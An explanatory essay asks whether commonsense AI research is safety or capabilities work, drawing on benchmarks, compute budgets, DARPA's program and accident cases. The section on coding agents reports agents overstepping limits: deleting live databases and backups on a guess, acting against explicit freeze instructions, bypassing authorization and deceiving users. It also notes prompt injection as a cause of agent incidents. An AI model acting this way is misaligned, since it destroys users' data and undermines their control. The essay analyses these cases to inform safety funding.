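# Does commonsense reasoning research count as AI safety work or as capabilities research?

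## What commonsense research is and why its label matters

Commonsense research is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to give machines an everyday understanding of objects, people and consequences, for example that a dropped glass breaks or that someone running for a bus doesn't want to stop and chat. The work is nearly as old as AI itself. More recently, some researchers have presented it as AI safety work and asked for safety funding.

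Suppose a funder has a safety budget (money, staff or computing power reserved for reducing the risks of AI) and receives a proposal to improve an AI system's common sense. The applicants argue that a system with a better grasp of the world will misread fewer instructions and cause fewer accidents, meaning unintended harms that result from the system's errors or misjudgments of its situation. A reviewer could accept this and still object that such a system will mostly just be better at everything, that companies already pay for this work because it sells, and that a more competent system acting on its own may add risk.

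### Common sense and world models

Commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, people and situations that almost any adult would draw. Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Mooney, in which a man goes to a restaurant, orders a steak and leaves a big tip. It is obvious that he ate steak, though the story doesn't mention eating.

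Conclusions like this are guesses, and one more fact can overturn them, such as that the steak came burnt and he sent it back. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, treats this as a central feature of everyday reasoning and one reason strict logic captures it so badly. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, describe common sense as the ability to apply ordinary knowledge to practical goals, so a machine needs more than the ability to recite millions of obvious facts. The difference matters to funders because helping a system know more and helping it act better are two different things to fund.

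A world model is a model of how a system's surroundings work, either inside the system or separate from it, that the system uses to predict what will happen next or what an action will cause. It matters most for an agent, an AI system that takes actions toward a goal over many steps, in software or through a robot. The agent uses the world model to predict the results of each possible action, scores those results against its goal, and takes the action with the best score. In symbols, an agent in situation *s* picks the action *a* that minimizes the expected value of *C*(*f*(*s*, *a*)), where *f* is the world model and *C* measures how bad each outcome is.

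Suppose a household robot has to remove the cloth from a table with a glass on it. It can pull the cloth, which takes 10 seconds, or carry the glass to the counter first, which takes 40 seconds in total. Its designers count a broken glass as 100 lost seconds. Using a crude world model, the robot estimates a 5 percent chance of breakage, so the expected loss from pulling is 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15 seconds, and it pulls the cloth. With a better model, it estimates a 60 percent chance. The expected loss from pulling is then 10 + 0.60 × 100 = 70 seconds, so the robot carries the glass to the counter first.

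The goal was the same in both cases, and the glass survived only because the forecast improved. But if the penalty for breakage is zero, the robot with the excellent world model pulls the cloth even though it correctly predicts that the glass will break, because pulling takes 10 seconds and carrying takes 40. Much of the disagreement over commonsense research arises because some people have in mind the robot that is penalized for breakage and others the one that isn't.

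### From hand-written rules to learned models

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described a program of roughly this kind at a conference in 1958. His example, in McCarthy (1960), *Programs with Common Sense*, is a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts from 16 premises, including that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that a person can walk within a home and drive within a county. One rule describes what an action brings about, and another chains two actions together. These premises and rules form a small world model, written entirely by hand, from which the program can deduce that the man should walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

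The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected in the discussion that McCarthy's rule for "at" lets the program infer "A is at C" from "A is at B" and "B is at C". If "at" means something like "near", the program would conclude that everything is near everything else.

Later projects ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Cyc, a hand-built store of everyday knowledge, was started in 1984 to cover what a reader needs to know to follow 400 encyclopedia articles. More than three decades later it held over 25 million assertions but, according to Quanta Magazine, still had little influence on the rest of AI. The difficulty is that everyday rules have more exceptions than anyone can write down. For example, going outside in the rain makes you wet, unless you're under something.

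Learning from text avoided much of this. In 2019 Yejin Choi's group built COMET by taking a language model, a program that learns to continue text, and training it further on a collection of everyday causes and effects. Human judges found 77.5 percent of its new inferences plausible, compared with 86 percent of entries that people had written. When told that Gary stacks logs and drops some matches, COMET inferred that he wanted to start a fire, whereas the plain language model GPT-2, given a similar prompt, had suggested that he would start an "ick".

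DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a Machine Common Sense program around the same time, and researchers began adding pictures and video to the text. Today's large language models pick up most of their common sense from general training rather than from a list of everyday facts. Companies such as AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, now build world models as their main business. Much of the progress therefore came from work that nobody did for the sake of safety, which at least makes it harder to justify paying for more of it from a safety budget.

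### What current models can and cannot do

On text questions, AI models have nearly caught up with ordinary people at commonsense reasoning. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, which its makers chose because people did better on them than models did. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent. The SimpleBench team has since removed its statement that people outperform every model.

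Models still make silly mistakes. In February 2026 the company Opper AI asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. According to Cnews.cz's *Mám jet do myčky autem, nebo jít pěšky?*, 42 of them advised walking, which would leave the car at home. Only five answered correctly in all ten trials. (Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent got it right, so "almost any adult" may be a bit generous.) *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience, meaning that the models respond to the stated distance and miss the unstated requirement that the car be there. McCarthy's premises would have failed here too, since his rule for going somewhere moves the traveler but not the car. But one question is a weak test, as *BrainBench* (2026) also notes, and most of those 53 models are now well behind the best.

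Google DeepMind published a better measure in November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related variants. Some of that fall is arithmetic, because a system that is right 97 percent of the time gets four independent tries all right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The lower number is still more worrying, because an agent has to be right many times in a row.

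Most of the remaining failures are in visual perception. Kelly and colleagues traced 73 percent of the wrong answers to it, in tasks such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The gap between people and models is far wider on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of 522 tasks with images and video that Scale AI and the startup Elorian released in October 2026. People scored 93.1 percent. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent and the median model scored 30.9 percent, as the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). One task is to judge whether two more books would fit on the library shelf shown. They would fit in the existing gaps, but three leading models answered no on all three attempts, according to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026).

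Of more than 8,500 wrong answers on that test, 94 percent came from missing something in the picture and only 5 percent from faulty logic, and letting the models reason more didn't help. A research proposal is therefore better justified by models' trouble reading physical scenes than by the funny text mistakes of a few years ago, which have mostly gone away.

### More capable, and perhaps safer

Whether closing that gap counts as safety work depends on a few terms that people often confuse. General capabilities are how well a system performs across ordinary tasks, whatever goal it is used for. Alignment is how closely a system pursues what its developers and users intend. The robot with no penalty for breakage was capable but badly aligned. Alignment is only one part of safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists it beside robustness (coping with unusual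 or hostile conditions), monitoring (spotting hazards) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the wider setting where people use AI).

Hendrycks and Mazeika observe in the same paper that improving an agent's world model makes it more generally capable and can also make it less likely to cause unintended consequences. This observation illustrates the difficulty with commonsense research. They give it as an example of how capability and safety are linked, but they don't measure the effect. They also warn that greater intelligence helps a system avoid failures and equally helps it do damage if someone directs it to or its goals are bad.

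They use the term "capabilities externality" for an unwanted gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work meant to improve safety. They want safety research to make differential progress, which means improving safety more than rising general capabilities would have anyway.

In an invented example, robot A finishes 60 out of 100 household jobs and breaks something in 10. Robot B also finishes 60 but breaks something in only 5, which is differential progress. Robot C breaks something in 5 as well but finishes 80, so it is safer than A on this one measure but comes with a large capabilities externality. The comparison doesn't show whether C is differential progress, because that depends on how often robots that finish 80 jobs break things when nobody has made a special effort to prevent it. If they break something in 5 jobs, the safety work added nothing that ordinary development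 wouldn't have delivered. If they break something in 9, most of the improvement came from the safety work.

### What depends on the label

A foundation that funds only safety work has to decide whether a commonsense research proposal is eligible for a grant before judging its quality. Any money it gives to the project can't go to monitoring or alignment.

Companies have made promises in the same terms. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets toward safety and ethical use. It cited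 estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

More recent proposals set safety budgets in compute instead of money. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests a legal minimum for safety research that would start at around 5 percent of a company's compute and later rise to about 25 percent. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November forum post by ptd (2026), asks for the same 25 percent once models score 205 on a public capability index.

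Actual spending looks much lower, at least at the one company with a recent figure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracks its compute. About 6 percent of its research and development compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic considers the estimate conservative, and some safety research depends more on people than on compute. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluation as examples of safety work, but not commonsense training.

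Suppose a company devotes 6 percent of its research compute to safety, and a rule requires one-third. If it already uses another 28 percent to train world models and may count that as safety, it reaches 34 percent without changing any experiments. The rule's effect therefore depends on how it defines safety. Gan finds something similar in a formal model of how a lab divides its compute. The lab gives up little by committing early to a constant safety share, unless the safety work also advances capability, as commonsense research clearly does.

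### Three answers

Some people say that commonsense research is safety work. Brachman and Levesque argue that nobody should deploy a system billed as autonomous unless it has common sense, and they point to self-driving cars that fail, sometimes fatally, when something falls outside their training. This is a good reason to keep such systems off the road, but a weaker reason to spend a safety budget on developing the ability they lack. Similarly, surgeons shouldn't operate without knowing anatomy, but that doesn't mean a patient-safety fund should pay for medical school.

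Others classify commonsense research as capabilities work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to audit how AI companies use their chips. They count any compute with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. This rule would include nearly every world-model project. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that general capabilities are not neglected, so safety researchers can leave them to others. The strict rule makes sense for an audit, because a company might relabel capabilities work to hide it. But a funder who applied it without exceptions would also reject some legitimate safety research, since making models more truthful, for instance, often makes them more accurate too. Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give.

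The remaining answer is that it depends on the project. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. Its main remedy is to make companies publish all results from their safety compute, so that they gain no private advantage from passing off capabilities work as safety. For its own forecasts, it assumes that a 25 percent safety share would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent spent on them directly, which is a fifth of the safety share. Nobody has measured this ratio, but it gives funders a sense of how much spillover people who worry about AI risk are prepared to accept.

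"It depends" seems the most defensible of the three answers, but a funder can't use it without knowing what it depends on. A funder can't tell from the title alone whether a proposal to "improve common sense in household robots" means a bigger video model that lets the robot take on twice as many jobs or a small separate checker that stops it from pulling the cloth.

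## Sorting proposals by what they would build

The simplest way to tell those two robot projects apart is to ask what each would produce. Applicants deliver a trained model, a dataset, software or a set of test questions rather than the ability we call common sense, and other people can use these products for purposes the proposal never mentioned. Once reviewers know what the product is, they can ask who would use it, what else those users could do with it, and how much work it would take to turn it into a better agent.

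Sorting comes first because the results of the later checks depend on what a proposal would build. A proposal's safety argument rarely helps with the sorting, since researchers can argue that almost any commonsense reasoning project would reduce accidents.

### Six possible products

The proposals that would improve an agent most directly offer general commonsense training for the agent itself. Applicants would deliver training data or a newly trained model for the agent's developer to use. A household robot that learns how glasses, cloths and people behave will get better at cooking and packing as well as at not breaking things. Large collections of everyday facts usually belong in this category too. A fact collection can't act by itself, as Brachman and Levesque point out, but a developer may only have to add it to the next training run.

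A world model that the agent plans with is nearly as close to capabilities research. The agent can use its forecasts to pursue any goal, so a developer could remove the penalty for breaking things without changing the world model. Other robot makers could use the model, and so could a team building a safety tool, so applicants can honestly describe it as safety work or as capabilities work.

A separate checker approves, refuses or scores actions that another system proposes. The company or household running the robot would use it to block bad plans. How much it also improves the robot depends on what it checks. Suppose the robot's plans work 60 percent of the time, and a perfect checker can tell in advance whether a plan will work. If the robot may draft up to three independent plans and carry out the first one that passes, its success rate rises to about 94 percent (1 − 0.4³) without any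 retraining. A checker that recognizes only breakage would improve the robot far less. It would stop the robot from pulling the cloth, but it couldn't tell a well-laid table from a badly laid one.

Of these proposals, tests of whether systems recognize hazards are the furthest from building an agent. Such a test might show a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove and ask what could go wrong. Buyers and regulators could use the scores to compare systems, and developers could use them to find weaknesses. A score doesn't make a robot more skillful, but training on the test questions, or on new ones like them, could.

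A simulator is intended for testing teams, who want to find a robot's mistakes, such as dropping a glass, before it makes them in the real world. But developers could also use the same simulator to train the robot by having it repeat the tasks many times, which may require little more than a reward signal and computing time.

The remaining product is a method that makes an agent ask, or hold back, when an instruction is unclear. Suppose someone tells the robot to clear a table that has a half-finished jigsaw on it. If asking takes 15 seconds and wrongly putting the jigsaw away is as bad as losing 300 seconds, the robot should ask whenever it sees more than a 5 percent chance (15/300) that the owner wants the jigsaw left out. The agent's developer would install the method, and the person giving instructions would benefit. Brachman and Levesque likewise want autonomous systems to be open to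 advice. The method adds little to the robot's skill, but it can still increase autonomy, because owners who trust a robot to ask may leave it alone with longer jobs.

Real projects often yield two or three of these products at once, and a reviewer then has to sort the parts.

### DARPA's Machine Common Sense program

DARPA's program is a good case to practice on because the agency published its reasons, its requirements and many of its results. Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, listed four uses for a commonsense service that other AI systems could call on:

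- making sense of data from sensors and other sources
- checking whether an AI system's actions are reasonable and safe, especially in new situations
- communicating and working with people
- transferring what a system has learned to new tasks without much retraining

Only the second is mainly about safety, and it closely describes a separate checker. Working with people is partly about safety, since a system that understands them should misread fewer instructions, but it also makes the system more useful. Transfer to new tasks is close to a definition of general capabilities. Gunning stated that the benefit of success was that it could accelerate the development of AI for defense and commercial applications.

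The paper then proposed building two services. One would learn from experience, like a child, about objects, places and agents (people and other beings that act on purpose). The other would read the web and answer everyday questions. Neither is a checker, although a team could have built one on top of either.

The formal call for proposals, DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), followed five days later. It repeated the four uses but dropped the word "safety" from the one about checking. The change may be only editorial, because the call's opening sentence still mentions monitoring the reasonableness of actions. The deliverables are more informative than the wording. DARPA asked teams for computer models with the abilities of an 18-month-old, a test environment for those models, and a store of general knowledge that could answer questions.

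The targets followed the same plan. By the fourth year, the childlike models were supposed to match human performance on 80 percent of the milestones for predicting events and 50 percent of those for solving problems. The question-answering systems had to answer 80 percent of the questions correctly in each of five sets about everyday events, objects and social behavior. A team could have met all these targets with a system that never examined another system's plan.

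One of the planned tests looks a bit like checking. Psychologists study infants by showing them something impossible, such as an object passing through a wall, and measuring their surprise. DARPA wanted the models to produce a similar surprise signal. This signal detects events that break the rules of the physical world, so it would miss most accidents, which follow those rules. When a robot pulls the cloth and the glass falls, a good model of physics shouldn't produce the signal, because the fall is the expected result. A checker also needs some way to recognize that the expected result is bad.

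The test environment was meant for training as well as testing from the start. DARPA asked a single team to provide the infrastructure for both, along with sample problems for the developers, though the developers had to design their own training. DARPA also encouraged open-source releases so that later users could build on the results, and it described rapid advancement of AI as a key goal. Open release is good for science, but it also means a funder can't count on the product staying with the people who wanted it for safety.

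DARPA didn't budget the work as safety research either. Its March 2019 budget documents list $13.5 million for Machine Common Sense in 2019 and $16.8 million for 2020. A separate program to protect AI systems from deceptive data and attacks was listed at $6.1 million and $17.2 million for the same two years. The commonsense program came to $70 million in all, according to the defense news site C4ISRNET (2022).

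### What the program produced

By June 2022, three years in, the results DARPA (2022) publicized were mostly about robots that moved better. A four-legged robot from Berkeley adapted its walk to changing terrain after training entirely in simulation. Cassie, a two-legged robot at Oregon State, learned to walk on a treadmill for several minutes while carrying shifting loads such as sloshing liquid, which had previously made it fall over immediately. A robot hand grasped unfamiliar objects more than 93 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for existing methods. Other teams were forecasting human actions up to 30 seconds ahead and building a large store of everyday knowledge.

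A robot that doesn't fall over or drop things is safer to stand next to, so these results have some relevance to accidents. But they are improvements to the acting agent, and DARPA's summary doesn't mention a checker. Howard Shrobe, who was managing the program by then, told C4ISRNET that such robots could eventually replace soldiers in particularly dangerous situations, which would protect the soldiers from combat rather than from the risks of AI. Shrobe also expected that being able to train robots quickly in simulation would attract everybody in the field, which is a practical example of the conversion from testing to training.

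The DARPA program paid one team to build a battery of controlled experiments, based on infant research, to find out what AI systems understood about objects, places and agents. The psychologist David Moore described this work in a talk looking back on the program, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*. He said DARPA had funded the program in the hope of advancing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities. The tests could reveal weaknesses in AI systems' basic understanding, but they didn't measure whether a system recognized hazards.

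The work closest to the checking use came from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and was partly funded by DARPA's program. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a language model that judges whether everyday actions are acceptable. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) then used Delphi to improve the behavior of GALAD, an agent that plays text adventure games. These games often reward players for acts such as breaking into a house and stealing what's inside.

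Delphi was too large to consult at every move, so the researchers used it in advance to weight the training examples for a small language model, which learned to suggest moves from records of earlier games. Each example's weight was 1 − *P*(bad), where *P*(bad) was Delphi's estimate of the probability that the move was bad. A move with an estimated 90 percent chance of being bad counted a tenth as much as a harmless one. GALAD then learned by trial and error which of the suggested moves earned points.

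Across 25 games, GALAD had a 4 percent higher completion score than the next best agent. It also did 25 percent less harm per unit of progress than the least harmful rival, and its total harm score was 15 percent lower (1.26 against 1.48). All of these agents played badly, and GALAD collected only 3.76 percent of the available points on average. The harm labels were also rough. Crowd workers who judged a sample of moves agreed with the games' labels about good and bad only 67 percent of the time.

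Still, this is evidence that commonsense judgment can reduce harmful behavior, and the reduction was larger than the gain in performance. But Delphi was not a separate checker, because it did its work before GALAD began to learn the games, and nothing reviewed GALAD's moves afterward. A variant that also used a smaller judge to steer the agent's choices did slightly worse on both harm and completion, so a developer would have had little reason to keep the judge.

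The researchers also reversed the weighting so that the small model favored moves Delphi rated as bad. The resulting agent's harm score was 2.20, about 75 percent higher than GALAD's, and it completed slightly less of the games than GALAD did. Delphi's ratings can therefore be used to make an agent more harmful about as easily as to make it less harmful.

Researchers outside DARPA's program worked on more literal checkers. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, describes monitors that compare the output of part of a system with a store of reasonable concepts, and presents them as a design for safer machines. Within DARPA's program, nobody seems to have built the general service that Gunning had described for checking any AI system's actions. DARPA doesn't appear to have published a final report, so a team may have built one without much publicity.

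DARPA said it wanted more capable AI, so this is not a criticism of the agency. But a safety funder who had paid for the program because of the checking use would mostly have got better robots, models of infant thinking and question-answering systems.

### Arguing for one product and budgeting for another

A proposal can make the same mismatch harder to see. In an invented example, applicants ask for $1 million for "Common sense for safer household robots". Most of their proposal is about how a separate checker would stop a robot from pulling the cloth from under a glass, and the budget is on the last page.

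| Item (invented) | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Collect video of household tasks | $250,000 |
| Train the robot's planning model on the video | $450,000 |
| Run robot trials and count completed jobs | $180,000 |
| Build the checker | $80,000 |
| Test whether the checker catches hazards | $40,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 |

The checker and its test account for $120,000, or 12 percent of the budget. The rest pays for a better planning model and for trials that measure how many jobs the robot finishes. If the project runs late, the applicants could drop the checker and still deliver a robot.

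The applicants may not be trying to mislead anyone. They could fairly reply that the checker also needs the video and the training, because it has to predict what an action will do. The reviewer can then ask whether the $450,000 trains a model for the checker or the model the robot plans with, and why the larger set of trials measures finished jobs instead of prevented breakages. The funder could also offer to pay only the $120,000. If the applicants answer that the checker is no use without the new planning model, they are asking for money to build a world model, and the reviewer should judge the proposal on that basis.

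## Checking whether missing common sense causes the accidents

Once reviewers know what a proposal would build, they can check its claim that more common sense will mean fewer accidents. The argument is good, and reviewers can test it because regulators and companies have published detailed accounts of what went wrong in a fair number of cases.

### No instruction lists everything to avoid

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might then short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such mistake in advance.

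Spoken instructions have the same gap. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) gives the example of a boy who hits a baseball through a window and hears his mother say "don't do that again". She means that he also shouldn't throw a stick near a lamp, but not that he should never move his arms. The boy can work this out because he knows about glass, property and angry parents. A machine that takes orders in ordinary language needs some way to infer the same unstated limits.

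Summers Stay adds that a model good enough for a task may still leave out what a robot needs to know to act safely. A box-moving robot can do its job knowing only about boxes and floors, so its training may never cover the things it could break. To check its plans for harm, it needs a model of its wider surroundings. Brachman and Levesque would expect this gap to show up when something unusual interrupts a routine, which is when people fall back on common sense. This is a large part of why they oppose deploying autonomous systems that lack common sense.

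But the vase example doesn't quite prove supporters' point, because Amodei and colleagues attribute the harm to a wrong objective. The harm would occur even if the robot had learned everything perfectly. The household robot with no penalty for breakage had the same problem. Amodei and colleagues have a separate category for systems that have the right objective but act badly because their beliefs are wrong, and a better world model directly fixes only that category. Summers Stay cites the same paper but blames side effects on a poor model of cause and effect, which is also a real problem but needs a different fix.

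Supporters can reasonably reply that the designer wanted the robot to move the box within commonsense limits, so the system needs some knowledge of those limits. Amodei and colleagues consider a shortcut, penalizing the robot for any change to its surroundings, but such a robot would also try to stop people from changing things. Comparing the robot's plan with doing nothing works better, but doing nothing is a bad baseline when the robot is holding a heavy box. Each shortcut seems to need some judgment about which changes matter, and Summers Stay concludes that building the richer model is unavoidable.

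### Sorting accidents by cause

A reviewer can test the argument on a real accident by writing down the everyday fact that would have stopped a sensible adult, then looking for evidence that the system had that fact when it acted. The reviewer can use this evidence to assign the accident to one or more of four causes. The examples use the household robot from earlier, with the cloth and the glass.

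| Cause | What went wrong | Example with the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The system didn't know something almost any adult knows | The robot puts the chance of breakage at 5 percent when it is really 60 percent |
| Wrong weight | The system had the fact but gave it too little weight | The robot expects a 60 percent chance of breakage but counts a broken glass as 10 lost seconds instead of 100 |
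| Went ahead anyway | The system had good evidence that the action was harmful or off limits, and continued for the sake of its task | The owner has said not to touch the table, and the robot clears it because clearing tables is its job |
| Outside fault | Permissions, sensors or human supervision failed | A remote helper tells the robot that the table is empty |

With the wrong weight, the expected loss from pulling is 10 + 0.60 × 10 = 16 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for moving the glass first. The robot therefore pulls the cloth even though its forecast is accurate, and more video of falling glasses wouldn't change that.

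Only a missing fact is plainly a gap in common sense. Giving a known fact the wrong weight may also count as one, because Brachman and Levesque's definition requires a system to use its knowledge, and a system that knows about deep water but drives into it isn't using what it knows. The fairest approach is to count the accidents twice, once with missing facts alone and once with wrong weights included.

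Logs of what the system detected are good evidence of an accident's cause, and so are experiments that show the system the same inputs again. The maker's own account is weaker. An AI model's explanation after the fact is the weakest, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

### Driverless cars

Some of the best-documented cases are from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it must file a report with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, whenever it recalls its software. A reviewer should keep in mind that the diagnosis in each report is Waymo's own.

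In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August update changed how they predicted other road users' behavior, they sometimes wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus and moved. The cars had already responded correctly to the bus, so the main cause was that the software gave too much weight to getting out of the way, and the miscalculation triggered it. Waymo's repair stopped the software from ranking getting out of the way above staying stopped.

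This case is a little uncomfortable for people who want to fund world models, because the existing feature had not caused this behavior until Waymo changed the forecasts that fed into it. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations.

The diagnosis may also have been incomplete. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and asked a remote human helper whether the bus had active signals.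 The helper answered "No", and the car drove past. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (Latapie, 2025) treats reliance on remote helpers as a sign that driverless cars lack common sense. The incident gives this view some support, since a car that was sure of what it saw wouldn't have asked, but the car was behaving correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer.

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The software seems to have given the risk the wrong weight here too. But a car whose software poorly predicted what deep water does to cars would behave the same way, and the report doesn't explain why the car kept going. Waymo's interim repair used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars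 away from roads likely to flood, which doesn't require adding any common sense to the software.

The clearest commonsense gap appeared in May 2026, when a Waymo car stopped at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the intersection looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software didn't keep following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Almost any adult knows that a stop signal still applies when a truck passes in front of the person who gave it. But closing such a gap doesn't always require a research program. Waymo addressed this one with a software update, which it finished rolling out on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls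 self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Incidents in freeway construction zones make a better case for commonsense research. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they hadn't recognized. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. From that wording, a reviewer can't tell whether the cars weighed the hazards wrongly or didn't know they were in a construction zone. It's also unclear whether the cars failed to see the signs properly or failed to understand what the scene meant, and only the second would be a failure of common sense.

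Waymo updated its software in June to improve both what its cars recognize and what they prioritize. Between October 1 and November 9, its cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and California barred them from its freeways. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision, and Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Still, a company with strong reasons to solve the problem has had trouble getting its cars to interpret a scene that most drivers understand at a glance. Applicants with a new idea for interpreting such scenes could fairly cite these incidents.

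Some cases should stay unsorted for now. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. Waymo reported that the injuries were minor. A careful adult would expect children there and slow down. NHTSA's notice opening the investigation didn't include enough detail to tell whether the car did so, or whether slowing further would have helped.

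### Coding agents that deleted data

Coding agents work with files and databases, where the relevant facts are often too technical to count as common sense. On April 24, 2026, an agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It also deleted the backups, all within nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes the agent as saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a separate copy used for testing.

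Ordinary adults don't know which storage volumes a particular cloud provider shares between environments, but they do know to check before permanently deleting something. The agent apparently had this knowledge too. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, when PocketOS's founder asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had broken its principles by guessing instead of verifying. That reply is weak evidence of what happened inside the model nine seconds before the damage.

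The fault outside the agent is much clearer. The agent had an access token that worked on the live system, and the cloud provider let it delete a whole volume without a confirmation step. gu-log contrasts this with GitHub, a site for storing code, where users must type a project's full name before deleting it. Tighter permissions would have prevented the loss regardless of what the agent knew about databases.

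An earlier case had even less to do with missing knowledge. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists an agent on the coding platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and after repeated instructions not to make any. Without a record of the agent's reasoning, a reviewer can't tell whether it gave the instructions too little weight or knowingly disregarded them, but knowing more everyday facts probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

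Some coding failures do look like gaps in common sense. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that set up cloud services for a small development project without checking prices or the size of the data. Most people spending someone else's money would have checked the price, but the agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost roughly $30.

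Larger collections suggest that cases like this are a minority. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures in public problem reports about coding tools, 170 of which involved lost data. The most common types were constraint violations, destructive operations, authorization bypasses and deception. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 coding sessions and includes many milder problems, failure to follow instructions was the largest cause, at 36 percent. Breaking a written rule is different from missing one that nobody thought to mention. The study also includes examples closer to missing common sense, such as agents that took a question about code as permission to change it.

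*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 agent incidents by cause, which gives a rough upper limit on the share of accidents that missing common sense explains. Untrusted instructions, such as commands that an attacker hides in a web page, caused 82 of the incidents. Those aren't accidents in the sense used here, because somebody intended them. Of the other 117 incidents, 25 involved an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong file path, recipient or amount. If all 25 counted as missing facts, missing common sense would explain about 21 percent of the 117. That assumption is generous, because many such facts are technical. In another 27 incidents, agents went beyond their assignment, and a further 27 were high-impact actions that should have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower access. The percentage is only a rough guide, because the labels came from summaries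 of the incidents and the collection includes events in companies' own tests.

Failed tasks give supporters stronger evidence. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 unsuccessful runs by coding agents on a standard test and traced most failures to epistemic errors, roughly mistakes in what an agent believes or how it uses evidence. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, but half were still recoverable until around step 12, so a separate checker would often have a few steps to catch the mistake. However, these runs were failures to finish a task rather than accidents, and the models dated from 2025.

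### Models that discounted the evidence

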